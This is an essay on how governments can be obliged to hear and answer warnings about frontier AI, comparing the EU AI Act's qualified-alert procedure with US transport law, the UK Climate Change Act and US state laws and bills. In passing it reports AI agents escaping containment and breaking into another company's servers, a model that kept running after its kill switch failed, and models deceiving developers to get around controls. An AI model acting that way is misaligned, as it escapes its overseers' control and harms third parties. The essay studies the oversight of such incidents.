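In 1941 British and American scientists disagreed about how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. One group thought 10 kilograms would be enough, the other gave a range of 2 to 100, and further experiments could narrow the gap. Managers repairing computers for the year 2000 could count the systems they had fixed and the days they had left. Loss of control over AI has no agreed measure like these and no date. AI-enabled cyberattacks are closer to the older cases, because testers can measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. An office with a mandate for AI-enabled hacking could therefore show whether it was making progress, while one with a mandate for loss of control would have trouble even judging its own progress.

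The leading nuclear physicists worked mostly at universities, and Bush could put them in charge of his programmes. Many of the people who know most about frontier models, however, work for the companies that a government would be regulating. The SEC faced a similar problem, since its examiners kept asking Madoff to explain his own activities. But DTC held independent records that would have exposed him if anyone had asked for them. No outside body keeps a comparable record of what an AI company's unreleased models do in testing, so even an examiner who had learned from the SEC's failures might have no independent source to check.

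Einstein's letter asked the government to build something before Germany did, so foreign rivalry was a reason to agree. Rivalry works against most warnings about loss of control, which ask governments to slow or restrict American companies. Fear of China is the usual reason for refusing.

Of the four cases, Madoff's is probably the most similar to AI testing. His firm knew far more than its examiners and controlled most of what they saw. If CAISI gained a statutory mandate and the power to demand access but lacked enough people who could recognize a dangerous model, a developer could tell customers that the government had tested its system and found nothing wrong. Some of them would believe it, as Madoff's investors did, and take risks they would have avoided without the test.

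## Laws that oblige governments to hear, answer or act on warnings

Harry Markopolos sent the SEC several versions of his complaint about Bernard Madoff, and no law required anyone there to tell him what they had decided or why. Some laws give officials less choice. The weakest only ensure that an office receives certain information. Stronger ones impose a duty to respond, a legal obligation to answer a warning or recommendation within a set time. A few require the government to plan for a particular result, and a court can intervene if it doesn't. The European Union's AI Act has a formal procedure for expert warnings about powerful models, but officials have more discretion under it than a reader might expect from its two-week deadline.

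### The qualified alert

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task and include the frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office, with advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the panel's chair. Members serve for two years and may not work for an AI developer.

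If the panel suspects that a model is dangerous, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The procedure comes from the Act and from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. One or more members prepare an alert, on their own initiative if they wish. They need "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk".
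2. The panel votes. An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, which is 31 on a full panel of 60.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 90*, it must give a point of contact at the developer, the relevant facts, the reasons for the alert and any other information the panel considers relevant.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. If it decides against, it closes the alert. If it goes ahead, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented.
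5. Three members of the panel then advise the Commission on the measures it takes.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model that used less, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An alert can therefore bring a model under stricter rules even if the model has done no harm.

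Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer has to give them access. Article 93 lets it request that the developer comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists in September 2026 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

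Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

Most of this procedure is optional. The panel can choose whether to send an alert, and Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may exercise" its powers afterwards. The AI Office has to evaluate the alert and reach a decision, but it may lawfully decide to close it. The office can also ask for more information at any time before it decides. The alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies that information, so an official who wanted to avoid a decision could keep postponing the deadline.

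If the panel wants information from a developer and the AI Office refuses to request it, the regulation requires the office to give the panel its reasons. The office has no such duty under the regulation when it closes an alert about a dangerous model, although that is a more serious matter. The regulation also requires publication of most of the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it does not clearly extend this to alerts, so the public might never learn that the experts had given a warning.

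Experts also have little incentive to start an alert. The Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they start themselves. A member whom Commission staff have put in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel to request a developer's confidential information, and the AI Office can still refuse. A worried expert may therefore have to persuade 30 colleagues with public evidence alone. Some of these hurdles are reasonable, since an alert could badly damage a company and developers want to protect their trade secrets.

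### The first months of enforcement

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until it could enforce the rules a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so there was nobody to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

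The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, when the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

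The AI Office also introduced a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, with confidentiality protections, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An employee who has seen something alarming can use the whistleblower tool without first winning a vote, but the panel's regulation does not set the AI Office a two-week deadline for such a report.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took part. The panel then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office wanted to know about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the breach had affected the EU and what the companies had changed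 as a result.

The office sent the questions on 6 November, and Virkkunen discussed them with journalists in Lisbon three days later. The companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, a legal duty to report cannot inform the Commission, because the company lacks the information itself.

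As of early December 2026, neither the European Commission nor the panel appears to have announced a qualified alert. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions the panel's help with the questions but no alert. This is not necessarily a failure, because an alert is meant to make the Commission examine a danger, and it was already examining this one. The alert system would face a harder test if the panel were worried about a model and the Commission were not.

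Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers incidents like these. Some legal experts think the Act applies only to models already on the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Taken literally, this would let the Commission respond to an escape but not require precautions against one. A company could also challenge the official's interpretation in court.

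### Duties to respond in transport and climate policy

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but cannot make safety rules. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the secretary to answer in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the answer.

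The board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations. The board calculates this figure itself and includes recommendations to companies and state governments, which the 90-day rule does not cover, so the figure does not show how much the duty to respond contributes. The board also has a strong reputation and usually makes recommendations after a well-known accident, and both probably help a great deal.

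Adoption can still take decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board recommended technology that could prevent such collisions by stopping a train automatically. Congress did not require railways to install it until 2008, a month after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished the work in 2020. In the meantime, officials could meet their duty to respond by sending a written reply.

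A refusal can also be sensible. The NTSB has urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require safety seats for children under two, who are allowed to fly on an adult's lap. The FAA declined because families who had to buy another ticket might drive instead, and driving is more dangerous. Critics can check that reasoning, which would be much harder if the FAA had ignored the recommendation.

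Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, the law that the Big Ask campaign had sought, requires an independent Climate Change Committee to report to Parliament on the government's progress by 30 June each year. Ministers must respond by 15 October. The committee also recommends "carbon budgets", which are legal limits on emissions over five-year periods. If ministers set a budget at a different level from the one recommended, they must publish their reasons.

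Governments set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended, and Britain met the first three. Ministers were much slower to adopt the policies the committee recommended for cutting emissions, apparently because they find it harder to pay for such measures than to accept a distant target. In 2019 the committee found that the government had fully delivered only one of 25 critical policies. In 2024 it judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target.

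The Act also requires ministers to prepare policies that will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, and courts can enforce this duty. In 2022 the High Court found that the government's net zero strategy did not satisfy the Act, and in 2024 it ruled against the replacement too. Such a duty would be harder to write for AI. Officials can measure emissions in tonnes but have no comparable unit for loss of control over AI, so a judge would struggle to decide whether the government's plans were good enough.

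The American duty to give reasons would be easier to copy. The EU could require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert, leaving out anything that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The office would keep all its discretion but would have to justify its decisions.

### What American states require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are particularly useful because a company's most dangerous model may be unreleased.

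The Office of Emergency Services can pass what it learns to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it must also produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies. It cannot use SB 53 to delay a release or make a company repair a model. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a company failing to report an incident or breaking its own published safety rules. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

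The definition of an incident also leaves gaps. It covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent's break-in to another company's servers might not qualify if nobody was injured.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee these developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Officials should receive warnings sooner than under California's longer deadline, but a company may know little after three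 days, so its first report may be incomplete.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Auditors can look for problems that a developer has missed, whereas incident reporting works only if the developer notices that something has gone wrong and admits it. How much auditors find will depend on their access to unreleased models and on their independence, since an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to search less thoroughly.

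The duties in California and New York fall mainly on companies. An official who receives an alarming report does not have to answer it by a set date, as the Secretary of Transportation must when answering the NTSB.

| Law | What someone must do | What remains optional |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office decides on a complete alert within two weeks. | Sending the alert, using any power, and giving reasons for closing it |
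| US transport safety law | The Secretary of Transportation answers within 90 days and explains any refusal. | Adopting the recommendation |
| UK Climate Change Act | Ministers answer the annual report by 15 October and prepare policies to meet carbon budgets. | Adopting the particular policies the committee recommends |
| California's SB 53 | Developers report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. | Most action by the state, apart from an annual summary |
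| New York's RAISE Act | Developers report incidents within 72 hours, from 2027. | Most action by the state, apart from annual reports |

Congress could replace these state laws with a national law. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI rules that the administration considers burdensome.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

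This would deal with a developer that refused to let CAISI test its models. But under the bill, permission to deploy a model depends on whether the developer has taken part, not on how the model performs, so a model could do badly in every test and still be legal to release. The department would give Congress its findings and a plan for permanent oversight, and Congress would then have to decide what to do.

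The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let officials order a shutdown but would not require them to. A law like this would need to make developers test their switches. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and the model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually.

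Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will expire when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but a bill that imposed duties on President Trump's officials would still need his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers.

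### A new agency or an existing one

The bills also differ on who should do the work. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Representative Obernolte's bill would strengthen CAISI at the Commerce Department. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want a new federal department, and Gladstone had proposed a new licensing agency.

The Department of Energy is in some ways well suited to judging whether AI models are dangerous. It runs national laboratories with some of the world's fastest computers, and its staff design nuclear weapons, so they are used to handling dangerous secrets. But it could face a conflict in that role, because it also promotes the use of AI in science. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought the first job weakened the second.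 Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a separate regulator.

A new agency could avoid that conflict, but it would take time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. When it opened a year later, with staff and powers from existing regulators, it still had no permanent director.

Suppose an existing department could be ready in 6 months and then prevent 20 percent of the expected harm, while a new agency would need 24 months but then prevent 50 percent. If the danger stayed constant, the existing department would have prevented more harm in total for the first three years, and the new agency would have prevented more after that. People who expect very dangerous models within two years have good reason to prefer an existing department, even if they think a new agency would be better in the long run. A government could also start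 with the department and transfer the work later, although departments rarely give up staff and money willingly.

As a compromise, the EU and New York chose to put a new office inside an existing institution. The parent institution can provide lawyers, buildings and enforcement experience from the start, but it can also leave the office understaffed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October. By late November, civil society groups were pressing EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

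The best choice may depend on the danger. Taking responsibility for cyberattacks and biological weapons away from the agencies that already handle them would waste their experience. The case for a new office is stronger for loss of control, where that objection does not apply.

### False alarms, capture, ageing rules and paper compliance

Officials who must answer every warning may waste time on bad ones and become less attentive to good ones. But answering takes fairly little time. If each false alert took five people two weeks, a dozen a year would use about 8 percent of the working time of a 36-person unit. A mistaken recall would be much more expensive, so a law can reasonably require stronger evidence to make officials act than to make them answer. The EU's majority vote should also filter out many weak alerts, but it could block an expert who is alone in being right.

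Capture by industry is a more serious worry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for an exemption from competition law so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or building barriers against competitors. The state laws partly address his concern, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers and not on start-ups. Virkkunen has suggested that companies' talk of extinction could be marketing, but she has also said that a company should not sell a system it calls very dangerous, according to cash.ch. If regulators held companies to that, a company that called its system very dangerous as marketing would be unable to sell it.

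Keeping regulators independent of the industry is harder, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or may want to. The EU bars panel members from working for AI developers and publishes their declarations of interest. The declarations let outsiders see some of the members' connections to the industry, though the rules do not remove every loyalty.

Rules can also become obsolete. For example, thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training become outdated as training gets more efficient. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold, and the panel can prompt it to do so. In California, a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if legislators adopt them. A duty to respond should stay useful longer than a technical standard, because it does not require predicting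 what experts will worry about.

Paper compliance is probably the hardest problem. Companies and officials can meet every deadline without making anyone safer. British ministers, for example, answered the Climate Change Committee year after year while leaving most of its critical policies unfinished. Precise questions help. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every breach of containment, which is harder to answer vaguely than a question about their safety policies. A misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

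A written refusal also records who decided not to act, when and why, so officials who dismiss a good warning are more likely to face blame. They may write vague answers to avoid that blame, so an outside body, such as an auditor, a court or a legislative committee, has to read the answers and be able to demand better ones.
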